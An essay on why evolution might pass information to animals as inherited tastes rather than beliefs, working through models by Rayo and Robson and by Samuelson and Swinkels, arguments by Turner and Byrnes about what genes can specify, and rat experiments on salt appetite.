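Rayo and Robson use "autonomy" to mean how strongly an individual responds to its own signal. In this example, autonomy is 1 − λ, or 0.25, so if its reading of the autumn rose by 1 unit, the animal would store only 0.25 units more.

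The taste works well only as long as the animal's signal stays as unreliable as it was when selection set the coefficient. The coefficient equals the variance of the animal's signal divided by the variance of Nature's, here 3/1. Suppose the animal becomes much better at reading the autumn, so that the variance of its signal falls from 3 to 0.01 while the signal itself is still 4. The best amount to store is now about 4.06 units, because the animal's signal should get nearly all the weight. But the smaller variance only adds a constant to the animal's expected utility, so it still stores 8.5.

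An inherited belief would have adjusted to the quality of the animal's own signal. An animal born believing that the winter would require about 10 units, with a variance of 1, would combine this belief with its signal by Bayes' rule. It would store 8.5 units when the signal was poor and 4.06 when it was good.

| Animal | Stores, poor signal | Expected loss, poor signal | Stores, good signal | Expected loss, good signal |
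|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only fitness, knows only *t* | 4 | 21 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Has the taste term | 8.5 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 19.7 |
| Wants only fitness, inherits a belief about *s* | 8.5 | 0.75 | 4.06 | 0.01 |

Selection could eventually reduce the coefficient to 0.01, but that would take generations, while an animal can improve its information within its lifetime. Until the coefficient falls, the animal with the taste does far worse than one with no inherited information.

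Some goals that substitute for a belief don't have this weakness. If Nature instead rescaled the utilities of the possible winters so that the animal cared most about those that require about 10 units, then in both cases the animal would store the same amount as one with the inherited belief. But a rescaled utility function has to refer to the winter's requirements, whereas Rayo and Robson's function needs to refer only to actions and offspring, and the number of offspring doesn't show whether an animal stored too much or too little.

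### What determines the strength of a desire

In the model, the strength of an animal's desire for something depends both on how much that thing contributes to fitness and on how much more Nature knows than the individual. If an individual takes two actions with separate hidden states, its utility function has two taste terms, each with its own coefficient λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the precision that Nature supplies. If both actions matter equally to fitness, but Nature supplies 90% of the precision about the first and 20% about the second, the coefficients are 9 and 0.25, so the first taste is 36 times as strong as the second.

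Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where the main dangers are polar bears and rivers. A single encounter with a river is less dangerous than one with a bear, but hikers encounter so many more rivers that rivers are the greater danger overall. Yet hikers worry more about bears. Rayo and Robson suggest this is because Nature's information about large animals with fangs and claws is precise compared with anything a hiker is likely to find out, and there are few good reasons to approach such an animal. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on conditions they can see. An inherited fear of bears can therefore be strong, but the decision to cross a river should be left more to the hiker.

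The anecdote fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because people would also fear a bear more than a river if their fear simply matched the danger of a single encounter. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing dangers that are equally serious per encounter but differ in how easily an individual can assess them.

In a later version of the paper, from April 2013, Rayo and Robson held that the best preference for an outcome depends on both its significance and the individual's ignorance of that significance. The abstract of their April 2014 revision mentions only the ignorance. The earlier wording fits the quadratic example better, because the coefficient in the taste term would double if mistakes about winter fat became twice as harmful, even if nobody's information had changed. In the 2014 version, Rayo and Robson also predict systematically biased choices in modern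 conditions and use the model to help explain the demographic transition.

The 2012 draft has another example, in which fitness is the earnings from effort minus its cost: σ*x* − *c*(*x*). The utility function that leads to the best choice is

U = σ*x* − *c*(*x*)/(1 − λ) + λ*sx*/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.75, the individual experiences the cost of effort as four times the real cost, but also gets a pleasure of 3*s* from each unit of effort. Tasks with the same real cost can have different experienced costs, depending on λ. Rayo and Robson find it plausible that a 10-kilometre walk feels like less effort with a magnificent view than on the way to work. If they are right, someone who estimated the energy a task took from how much effort it felt like would get the wrong answer.

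A desire can transmit Nature's information without containing it. Suppose that a second animal in the same place sees the first store 8.5 units of fat, and that its own reading of the autumn is 6, with the same variance of 3. Based on *s* and both animals' readings, it should store 8 units. The utility function *y* − 4(*x* − 8.5)² produces this choice, so the second animal needs only a desire to do as the first one did. The coefficient of 4 depends on the precision of the signals, and 8.5 is what the second animal saw. The number 10 isn't in its goal, so a biologist who examined that goal could find out how reliable Nature's information was, but not what it was. This effect might also help explain why animals learn some fears from one another more readily than others.

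### Too few offspring to learn from

So far each individual has faced its choice only once. An individual that faced the same choice repeatedly could learn from the results, but if it wanted only offspring, it would have very few results to learn from, so it might still need an inherited taste.

Robson and Robalino (2025) give a simple example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An animal with no initial preference tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring, or picks at random if they produced the same number. A produces more with probability 4/9 and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A two thirds of the time.

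An animal born with a preference for A always chooses it and has 5/3 offspring on average. The experimenter averages 14/9 after settling on an option. This difference of about 7% compounds over generations. If two equally large lineages faced this choice in every generation, and the trials produced no offspring, the experimenters would be only a quarter as numerous as the others after 20 generations. With ten trials of each option, the experimenter would choose wrongly only about 6% of the time, but it would have had around 30 offspring by then. In a stable population, each couple has on average only two that survive to replace it.

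An animal can get much faster feedback by valuing something that helps produce offspring but comes more often than they do. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, the individual faces a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble provides varying amounts of consumption, such as food, and each level of consumption leads to offspring at a certain rate. The individual's utility from consumption matches that rate. According to Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the individual alternates between the gambles and keeps a running total of the difference in utility. Once that total passes a fixed threshold, the individual commits to the gamble that is ahead.

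The individual doesn't need to know that food affects how many offspring it has. Its utility function already encodes how much each level of consumption contributes to reproduction, which is a lasting fact, so it only has to learn from experience which gamble is better in its local environment. Robson's paper also proves a converse, that any rule that achieves the evolutionary optimum for every possible pair of gambles must choose as if it had this utility function.

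Robson and Robalino apply the same division to diet. An animal has to decide where to look for each of several foods and how much time to spend on each. If the best locations never changed, selection could in principle fix the whole plan. Because they do change, selection can instead give the animal a utility function that reflects the value of each combination of foods, and leave the animal to choose where to look and for how long. If its prey moves to another valley, the animal can then change its plan while keeping the same utility function.

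Robson compares such a function to the scoring system of the chess program Deep Blue. The program can examine every continuation for only a few moves ahead, so it has to evaluate positions long before the game is won or lost, giving points for the remaining pieces and for features of the position. Programmers could set these points by analysing how much each piece contributes to the chance of winning across many complete games. The score for a rook would then summarise the results of thousands of games that the program had not played.

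Some animals handle problems of this kind well. Robson reports a 1978 experiment in which Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor gave great tits a two-armed bandit with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate gains to learn more about the alternatives, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum reward. This shows that animals can learn efficiently from frequent rewards, but it doesn't explain why they came to value those rewards.

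Vromen doubts that early animals could have followed Robson's rule, because keeping an accurate running total over many trials takes considerable memory. He finds it more plausible that an animal repeats its last choice if it was satisfied and otherwise switches. An animal that followed this simpler rule might switch back and forth forever, even with Robson's utility function. A utility function is therefore not enough for evolutionary success without the capacity to use it. Vromen also objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced two-armed bandits or competed with automata. These objections weaken Robson's account of how utility functions first evolved, but they don't refute the small-sample argument, since any animal that learns from results will do better with more of them.

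### Whether Nature could have passed on the fact itself

The theorem shows that a taste can produce the best action when the individual doesn't know *s*, but not that the individual had to be ignorant of it. In slides from May 2012, Rayo and Robson start with the first of three cases, in which *s* is communicated to the individual, and show that an individual that wants only fitness would then choose the best action. The model includes no disadvantage to either communicating *s* or instilling a taste, so it can't explain why evolution would favor one over the other. In their draft from later that year, they say only that direct communication is "not realistic", and allow that evolution's use of utility functions may have been "harmless phylogenetic happenstance".

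The example about immune systems only partly supports the premise. People are not born with an explicit theory of immunity, but the prior in the winter example is much simpler than a theory, since it consists of an estimate of 10 and a variance of 1. The taste term also requires two numbers, the 10 and the coefficient of 3. If selection can adjust a desire until it centres on 10 units of fat, something other than the amount of information must prevent it from adjusting an expectation in the same way. The prior would also have been more useful than the taste term once the animal's signal improved.

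The small-sample argument has a similar gap. Robson and Robalino compare an animal that inherits a preference for option A with one that inherits nothing and has to experiment. An animal that wanted only offspring but was born expecting more of them from A would also choose A every time. The comparison therefore shows that inherited information is valuable, but not that it has to be inherited as a taste rather than a belief.

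The case for tastes therefore depends on how animals' brains develop and evolve. Even Samuelson and Swinkels, who think tastes evolve far more easily than understanding, accept that people seem to be born with a basic, limited knowledge of grammar. This suggests that some information can be inherited in a form other than desire, and that the premise is better understood to mean that understanding is difficult, rather than impossible, to evolve.

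Vromen criticises Robson's sharp division between inherited utilities and unconstrained learning, in which genes fix what an individual wants but do not influence what it concludes from experience. Vromen points to another possibility, defended by evolutionary psychologists and others, that genes also make some things easier for an individual to learn than others. Part of the information passed on by evolution would then reach the individual through the way it learns.

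If so, the tastes should be weaker than the model implies. Suppose the animal in the winter example inherits a vague expectation of 10 units, with a variance of 3 instead of 1. After observing its own signal of 4, also with a variance of 3, it expects the winter to require 7 units. A taste coefficient of 1 is now enough to make it store 8.5. With the original coefficient of 3, it would store 9.25, because it would count part of the same information twice, once in its belief and once in its taste.

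## How a desire can correct a mistaken belief

The animal that stored fat for the winter reasoned correctly but lacked one piece of information. An inherited taste can also compensate for bad reasoning. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent gets information about its options but can't tell how much to trust it. Selection adjusts the agent's taste for an action until the taste offsets the resulting mistakes. An agent can evolve a strong taste for something of little value and no taste for something of great value.

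### One rule for every signal

As in the comparison with the three foragers, success is worth 1 and the agent accepts an option, such as a meal, whenever *y* + δ > 0. Here *y* is its taste for accepting, and δ is its estimate of *p* − *q*, where *p* is the chance of success if it accepts and *q* is the chance if it rejects. Both chances change between occasions. The agent receives noisy signals of *p* and *q* and converts them into estimates by the same rule, under which a higher signal always gives a higher estimate.

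The agent reasons badly because it has only one rule. Suppose a forager can see exactly how good a fruit is but has only a worthless hunch about what else it might find that day. A good reasoner would ignore the hunch and go by what foragers usually find, but this agent gives the hunch as much weight as the sight of the fruit.

Let Δ be the true value of *p* − *q*. Proposition 1 in Samuelson and Swinkels identifies the *y* that makes success most likely:

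E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The left side is the average true difference across all occasions when the agent's estimate is −*y*. At that estimate the agent is indifferent, because its taste, *y*, exactly offsets the estimate. The best taste therefore makes the agent indifferent at the same estimate that would leave a correct reasoner indifferent.

If accepting were better on average at that point, a slightly stronger taste would make the agent accept in more of those cases and succeed more often, and if accepting were worse, a slightly weaker taste would help. The model assumes that the average true difference never falls as the agent's estimate rises, so selection can reach the best taste through small changes.

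So *y* should be zero only if the two options really are equally good, on average, when the agent thinks they are. Errors far from that point do no harm. For example, an agent that expects a gain of 0.8 from a meal that really offers 0.3 will still make the right choice by eating it.

### Strong desires for things of little value

In the first example that Samuelson and Swinkels give, the average true difference is a straight-line function of the agent's estimate *t*:

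E[Δ | δ = *t*] = *a* + *bt*

Both *a* and *b* are positive. Setting the expression to zero at *t* = −*y* gives *y* = *a*/*b*. The slope *b* measures how informative the agent's estimates are. On average, an option whose estimate is higher by 0.1 is actually better by 0.1 if *b* is 1, but by only 0.01 if *b* is 0.1.

Three invented foods show how far the best taste can depart from the value of the food:

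| Food | *a* | *b* | Agent's average estimate of the benefit | True average benefit | Best taste *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Roots | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Berries | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Nuts and roots are equally good for the agent, but of the two, it should have a taste only for roots. Selection favors this taste even though the agent overestimates roots by 0.2 on average, because the best taste depends only on the doubtful cases, and in those the agent underestimates roots. When its estimate for roots is −0.2, the true average difference is zero. The agent should want berries most, although they do it only a quarter as much good as either of the other foods. Its estimates for berries are nearly worthless, so its taste for them should outweigh all but the most negative estimates.

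When *b* is close to zero, the best taste leaves the agent almost no choice. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example, since people can delay it for only a few seconds. Nobody is likely to have reliable information that they should stop blinking.

The second example has the same structure as the one about the forager and the fruit. The agent observes *p* perfectly, and *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The true *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent treats each signal as the true value, so δ is the signal about *p* minus the signal about *q*.

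An agent with a taste of *y* is indifferent when the random number exceeds *p* by *y*. The random number can't be higher than 1, so this happens only when *p* is between 0 and 1 − *y*, and the average *p* in these cases is (1 − *y*)/2. Proposition 1 requires this average to equal the true chance from rejecting:

(1 − *y*)/2 = 1/3

The best taste is therefore 1/3. It equals the true *q* only by coincidence, because the general solution is *y* = 1 − 2*q*. If the true chance from rejecting were 0.4, the best taste would be 0.2.

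This agent succeeds 50% of the time without a taste for accepting and about 52.5% of the time with the best taste. An agent that knew that *q* was 1/3 and ignored the random number would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the taste recovers a little under half of the loss. A better rule for interpreting signals would not help if the agent had to apply it to both signals, because an agent without a taste would still accept exactly when the first signal was higher than the second.

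The agent in this example is too optimistic about rejecting, since its random signal averages 1/2, but a taste can be useful even when the agent has no such bias. In a third example, accepting and rejecting each succeed a quarter of the time, and the agent's estimates of both are right on average. However, high values of *p* are rare, and the agent is seldom undecided when they occur. When it is undecided, accepting succeeds only about 18% of the time, so selection should give it a mild distaste for accepting.

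### What the strength of hunger reveals

An observer therefore can't work out how much a food is worth to an animal from how much the animal wants it, because the desire reflects the animal's error at the point where the animal is undecided. In the straight-line example, the desire also gives only the ratio of *a* to *b*. A taste of 0.2 fits the roots in the table, but it also fits a food with an *a* of 0.02 and a *b* of 0.1, which would be worth far less at the same average estimate. To work out the food's value, the observer would need to know how the animal's estimates relate to the truth.

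Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities fill gaps in an agent's predictions but deny that this makes utilities independent of fitness. If animals tend to underestimate both the benefits of good things and the harm of bad ones, the tastes that correct these errors will be positive for good things and negative for bad ones. They think this is likely because, in their view, feelings evolved before prediction, and an animal that predicted nothing would have needed its feelings to favour whatever was good for it. They admit that this history is speculative.

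They are not quite fair in attributing the opposite view to Samuelson and Swinkels. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels accept that an option with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, because a larger *a* leads to a larger *y*.

Korb and Brumley also ran simulations in which agents on a grid reproduced with small mutations in their utilities. The correlation between utility and fitness was about −0.012 when the agents began by overestimating an action, almost zero when they judged it correctly, and about +0.012 when they underestimated it. The signs match the prediction, but the correlations are tiny. Each simulation kept *p* and *q* fixed, a case that Samuelson and Swinkels set aside as trivial because selection can reward the right action directly. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how strong a desire should be when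 the right action varies.

### The steak on the table and the steak to be hunted

An agent may make different mistakes about the same food in different circumstances. Someone deciding whether to hunt can see tracks, weather and rival hunters, which all affect whether the trip is worthwhile, but someone deciding whether to eat a steak on the table has to judge how much a meal matters. That depends on things that are harder to know, such as whether a famine is coming.

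A taste for steak strong enough to make the agent eat a steak on the table would also send it on hunts it should avoid. Weakening the taste would prevent those hunts but make the agent pass up good meals. Selection could in principle attach separate tastes and fears to every way of getting food, but Samuelson and Swinkels doubt that these could be detailed enough, because the ways of getting food change too quickly.

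Their alternative is a utility that depends on which options are present, which they call choice-set dependence. The agent gets *y* from eating a steak in either situation. If a steak is in front of it and it doesn't eat, it also gets *z*, which may be negative. The sight and smell of the steak trigger *z*, so the agent doesn't get *z* when it turns down a hunt.

In one example, *q* is 1/2 in both situations and the agent's signal about it is again a random number between 0 and 1. The agent perfectly observes the chance that accepting will succeed. This chance lies between 3/8 and 3/4 for the steak on the table and between 1/8 and 1 for the hunt, with all values in each range equally likely. The average is 9/16 in both cases, but the chance varies more for the hunt. The agent is therefore more likely to be right when it thinks hunting is a bad idea than when it thinks the same of taking the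 steak.

The best *y* is 1/8 and the best *z* is −1/4, so the agent gets a push of 1/8 towards hunting and 3/8 towards eating what is on the table. The push towards the table is three times as strong, even though the two options have the same average value. This agent's chance of success at the table is about 56.6%, compared with about 55.5% for an agent with the same taste but no penalty.

Suppose the agent puts its chance of success at 0.5 if it accepts and 0.75 if it rejects. Hunting has a utility of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 and staying at home has a utility of 0.75, so it stays at home. At the table, eating also has a utility of 0.625, but refusing has a utility of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so it eats. By its own estimates, it would have been better off if nobody had served the steak.

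If the agent's estimates were 0.4 and 0.9, it would refuse the steak even at the table, but its utility would be 0.65 instead of 0.9. It would therefore have a reason to avoid the steakhouse even if it knew it would resist. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people put the cashews away before dinner. They think this inner conflict doesn't require a mismatch between modern life and the environment in which people evolved, because the penalty would have been useful in that environment too.

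The cashews are an anecdote, and other theories also explain problems of self-control. The best known is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. It explains why someone might lock food away from his future self, but it doesn't so easily explain why he would hide food he was sure he would resist. Samuelson and Swinkels find that better information usually goes with a weaker push, but they also construct a case in which the agent needs no push where its information is worse and a push against the option where its information is better.

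### Mistakes that an animal can't survive

An inherited fear can also make up for what an animal can't safely learn. Samuelson and Swinkels compare snakes with mushrooms. Suppose a snake's bite is always fatal, and anyone who crosses an infested swamp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bitten but otherwise notices nothing. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill.

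Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once. But someone who wrongly believes the mushroom is safe will almost certainly get sick, realise the mistake and stop eating that kind. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no such warning. After 700 crossings each, about half the people with this belief would be dead, and the survivors would have seen nothing to change their minds.

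Selection should therefore produce a fear of snakes that is stronger than the fear of mushrooms and that persists when someone says a swamp is safe. Many people do fear snakes and few fear mushrooms, which fits this prediction, although the probabilities are invented.

### Why a taste might be easier to inherit than a fact

In the example with the random signal, an agent that knew *q* did better than one with the best possible taste, so selection would have favoured that knowledge if it could have supplied it. Samuelson and Swinkels rule out that possibility by assuming that the agent has one rule for all signals. They concede that the assumption is unrealistic if taken literally, and use it to represent reasoning that is coarse compared with the range of situations animals face.

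One argument is that mutation and selection can produce a useful taste more easily than an understanding of why it is useful. Carrots contain vitamin A, which affects several aspects of health and, through them, reproduction. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, selection will favour those whose taste best helps them reproduce, however complicated the reason. An animal born understanding vitamin A would need a brain that represented the vitamin, its effects on the body and the consequences of those effects. Trial and error would have to find far more details to build such a brain than to strengthen a taste.

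Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a fairly complete description of basic grammar would take a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of current knowledge of nutrition would take thousands and would probably still guide eating less well than taste does. Individuals can't easily learn what they would need to know either, since each has so few children to learn from, and even many generations of plenty don't rule out a famine next year.

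This is a good argument against inheriting a science of nutrition, but, as with the winter fat, inheriting a number or two would often be enough. The agent with the random signal only needed to use 1/3 instead of the signal. Why selection would produce a taste rather than this small correction to a belief depends on what genes can build into a brain.

### What genes can specify

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes can't directly attach a feeling to a concept that a person learns during life. His main example is the fear of death. A child gradually forms a concept of death, probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Turner thinks the cortex starts out with largely random connections, so the neurons that come to represent death would differ from person to person. Because genes are fixed before the child learns the concept, they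 can't include instructions to connect those particular neurons to fear. An engineer who wants an artificial neural network to value trees has the same difficulty if they must write the instructions before the network has learned what a tree is.

Turner considers whether concepts might form in predictable places relative to one another, so that genes could locate the concept of a person by its distance from visual areas. He objects that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that relied on the usual location would miss the concept in them, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. He put the chance that genes can detect such thoughts at under 4%, raised it to 8% for several interesting kinds of thought after talking with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

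Miller (2022) objects in *The heritability of human values* that the same argument would also rule out the evolution of hearts and spines, which genes build without ever having to locate the finished organ. Gene variants that happen to build a better heart spread, and Miller sees no reason why a fear of death could not have evolved the same way. Turner replied that he accepts that selection can favour people who avoid death, but is asking how their brains come to do so as they develop. He doubts that the answer is a circuit that fires only when they think about death. Miller's objection shows that selection requires no understanding of what it produces, but it doesn't explain how genes could connect a feeling to a concept that has yet to form.

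Some comments on Turner's essay propose ways for genes to link feelings to learned concepts. One suggests that genes could supply a few rough examples of a thing and connect a feeling to whichever neurons later respond to them most strongly. Another points out that animals managed hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, so a learned concept that helps predict these older bodily signals would be linked to them from the start. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits more, but he wanted evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts.

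Steven Byrnes, whose work Turner credits, also thinks that genes can't locate learned concepts. His *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026), part of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that genes specify. The learning part includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has its own simpler processing for sight, taste and smell. Genes can, however, connect that part's innate detectors to innate responses, because they build both. A dark shape expanding above a mouse, for example, is often a diving bird, and a circuit in the mouse's brainstem apparently links a detector for such shapes to running away.

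The same arrangement can supply rewards. Byrnes describes an innate rule that treats certain patterns of sensory input as a sign that the animal is "probably eating something healthy and energy-dense" and triggers a favourable response. When the animal is undernourished, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces hunger and begins to reward the cortex for getting food. The cortex then learns which plants, places and actions lead to the reward. On this account, genes need only provide a detector on the tongue for something that carrots contain, without referring to carrots themselves. The animal forms its own concept of a carrot and learns to want one.

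Social feelings are harder to explain, because no simple detector responds to being admired or cheated. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025), a later part of Byrnes's series, suggests that a crude innate detector could train a more precise one. For example, goslings follow whatever suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is normally their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes proposes that a simple detector for mother-like objects trains another circuit to recognize this particular mother, then stops training it. He calls this plausible but says he has not read enough of the research to know whether it is correct. His 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still treats the link between innate drives and learned concepts as a problem to be solved, and sketches a solution.

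If Byrnes is roughly right, his account helps explain why a fact about food would be easier to inherit as a desire than as a belief. To build in the belief that carrots keep an animal healthy, genes would have to connect a learned concept of carrots to a learned concept of health, but they can't specify where either concept is stored. Genes can build in a taste by connecting a detector on the tongue to a reward signal, because they build both. The penalty for leaving a steak uneaten could work in the same way, since it needs only the sight or smell of the steak.

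The explanation covers only beliefs that involve learned concepts. Under it, genes could still build in an expectation that links two innate signals, such as a bitter taste and later sickness. Inherited information might also shape what the cortex learns. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, which draws on Byrnes's division of the brain, proposes that evolution built many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex. Some of those signals could improve an animal's predictions without changing its desires.

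Byrnes's account also limits which facts a taste can encode. An innate detector responds to a sensory cue, so it can replace knowledge about nutrition only where the cue and the nutrient occur together. An animal with an innate taste for sweetness would act as if it knew that ripe fruit provides energy, but it would get the same reward from a sweet substance that provides no energy.

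## What animals are born wanting and what they must learn

If genes can attach a desire only to what an innate detector responds to, animals should be born wanting the nutrients they can taste and should have to learn about the rest. Sodium and thiamine (vitamin B1) make a good comparison, because a rat needs both to survive but seems able to taste only sodium.

It is harder to tell whether the animal inherits a desire or a belief. A rat that seeks salt when it is short of sodium may want the taste for its own sake, as forager B wanted food, or it may be born expecting the taste to do it good. A belief should change in response to contrary evidence and should also affect other decisions, but few of the experiments tested either prediction.

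### The appetite for salt

Animals need sodium to maintain the volume of their body fluids, and land animals constantly lose it in urine and sweat. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Rowland, 2023) notes that most plants and most fresh water contain very little of it. Eating salt during a shortage has therefore long helped animals survive, and natural selection can track a fact that stays true for so long.

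In the 1930s, Curt Richter removed rats' adrenal glands, which produce a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium. *Richter and Sodium Appetite* (Krause and Sakai, 2007) recounts that the rats then needed to eat more salt to stay healthy, and did. They could have learned to look for salt because they felt better after eating it, so this doesn't show that the appetite was inborn. In *Salt appetite*, Stellar credits an experiment he and Epstein published in 1955 with showing that the appetite doesn't depend on learning.

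The clearest evidence of an innate want comes from rats that are short of sodium for the first time. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes a 1965 experiment in which Handal gave sodium-depleted rats their first salt solution. They drank vigorously within seconds of tasting it, even at a concentration that rats normally avoid. They did the same with sodium bicarbonate but hardly touched potassium chloride or calcium chloride. The rats had probably tasted salt before, since laboratory food contains some, but never as a pure solution and never while recovering from a shortage. They also started drinking too quickly to have noticed any benefit.

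The appetite for salt extends to food. Rowland reports an experiment by Bertino and Tordoff in which rats could choose between a low-sodium diet and the same diet with up to 8% added salt. In the first two hours, sodium-depleted rats strongly preferred the salted food, even at 8%, while other rats tended to avoid it.

Researchers have also found parts of the circuit behind salt appetite. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) recorded the activity of dopamine neurons, which respond to rewards, while rats tasted salt. The activity fell below its usual level in rats with enough sodium, but in depleted rats it rose even higher than it had for sugar. *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons* (2024) found that the adrenal hormone aldosterone no longer made mice consume more salt after they lost their HSD2 neurons. Both results fit Byrnes's suggestion that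 genes connect innate detectors to innate responses, and here the response also depends on the state of the body.

Experience can still alter salt appetite. Rats with enough sodium usually prefer a mild salt solution to water, but Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues found that a single day of drinking salt solution markedly changed this preference (*Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, 2014).

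### A lever that had only predicted disgust

In the experiments described so far, the rats could taste the salt. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a rat's first sodium shortage would also change its response to something it had only learned to associate with salt.

Researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber with several metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. The rat received the liquid regardless of what it did. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

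After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its liquid, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats had never been short of sodium before, and had always found such a strong salt solution disgusting. Yet they approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third lever.

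The rats didn't taste the salt again until later that day. When they did, they licked their lips and paws as they did for sugar, about 40 times as often as they had for salt on any previous day. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost most of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the 9% salt solution in the meantime.

A rat that stored only a value for each lever could not have done this. If it had recorded the salt lever as worth −3, that value would not include the reason the lever was bad, so a sodium shortage would give the rat no reason to revise it. It would have to approach the lever, taste the salt and gradually raise its estimate. The rats must instead have learned that this lever led to this taste, a small piece of a world model that no gene could have supplied, since no wild rat has ever met such a lever. They must also have inherited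 some tendency to value the taste during a shortage, because their own lives had not taught them to.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from an earlier model by Zhang and colleagues. The attraction of a cue is

Ṽ = *r* + log κ + γ*V*

where *r* is the value the animal has learned for the cue, κ represents the current state of its body and brain, and γ*V* is the discounted value of whatever comes next. In the state in which the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If *r* is −3 and nothing else follows, the cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 20. But a single κ for all cues would also have made the third lever attractive, since its learned value was about zero, and the rats ignored it. κ therefore has to be specific to cues for salt, and the rat can identify those only by remembering what each lever predicted. Robinson and Berridge accept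 that the change requires a memory of the taste itself.

The same combination is useful in the wild. Robinson and Berridge mention a report that elephants in Kenya chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain. Their appetite for salt let them use what they had learned about the place, even if they hadn't needed salt when they learned it.

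### Whether rats know what salt does for them

A rat born expecting the taste of salt to relieve its condition would also have run to the lever. One way to distinguish this expectation from an inherited desire is to test whether the information affects every plan that leads to salt.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether rats depleted of sodium will immediately return to an action that once produced salt. In an experiment by Krieckhaus and Wolf that Spector describes, thirsty rats learned to press a lever for water or for one of several salt solutions. The experimenters then depleted them of sodium for the first time, let them drink as much water as they liked, and disconnected the lever. Rats that had worked for a sodium solution pressed two to three times as often as the others. But Robinson and Berridge cite other experiments in which depleted rats didn't return to actions that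 had once produced salt until they had tasted it again while depleted. They suggest that a distinctive cue for salt can become attractive to depleted rats immediately, whereas rats relying on memories of what their actions produced are guided by how bad the salt used to taste.

*Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) compares the salt lever with an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later tested them thirsty, with both devices disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had been given sugar water and pellets while thirsty before the training, pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. It seems that rats have to discover that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, or at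 least that they can't apply this to a lever until they have experienced it.

Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, but the rats in the other experiment had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. On his account, the learning part of the brain predicts what is about to happen and the innate part determines whether that is good in the body's current state, but the prediction reaches the innate part only if the event is close in time. As evidence, he cites Balleine's finding that rats that had learned to press a food lever when very hungry kept pressing it when full, but then seldom opened the flap to get the food.

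If Byrnes is right, rats' failure to apply the value of salt to distant actions is weak evidence about whether they inherit a belief or a desire, because an animal can have either and be unable to use it in some of its decisions. The full rats in Balleine's experiment, for example, had plenty of experience with food and still failed to apply their lack of hunger to the lever.

Experiments have also tested what satisfies the appetite. Rowland describes one by Wolf, Schulkin and Simson in which depleted rats received enough salt to cover their deficit, either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. When offered salt solution up to four hours later, the rats given salt by mouth drank about 2 ml and those given it by tube about 3 ml, compared with 5 ml for rats that had received no salt. It took 16 hours for salt given by tube to reduce the appetite almost as much as salt taken by mouth.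 This suggests that rats want the taste as well as the sodium, although a rat that wanted to recover, and believed that a salty taste meant recovery, would also be less satisfied by salt it hadn't tasted.

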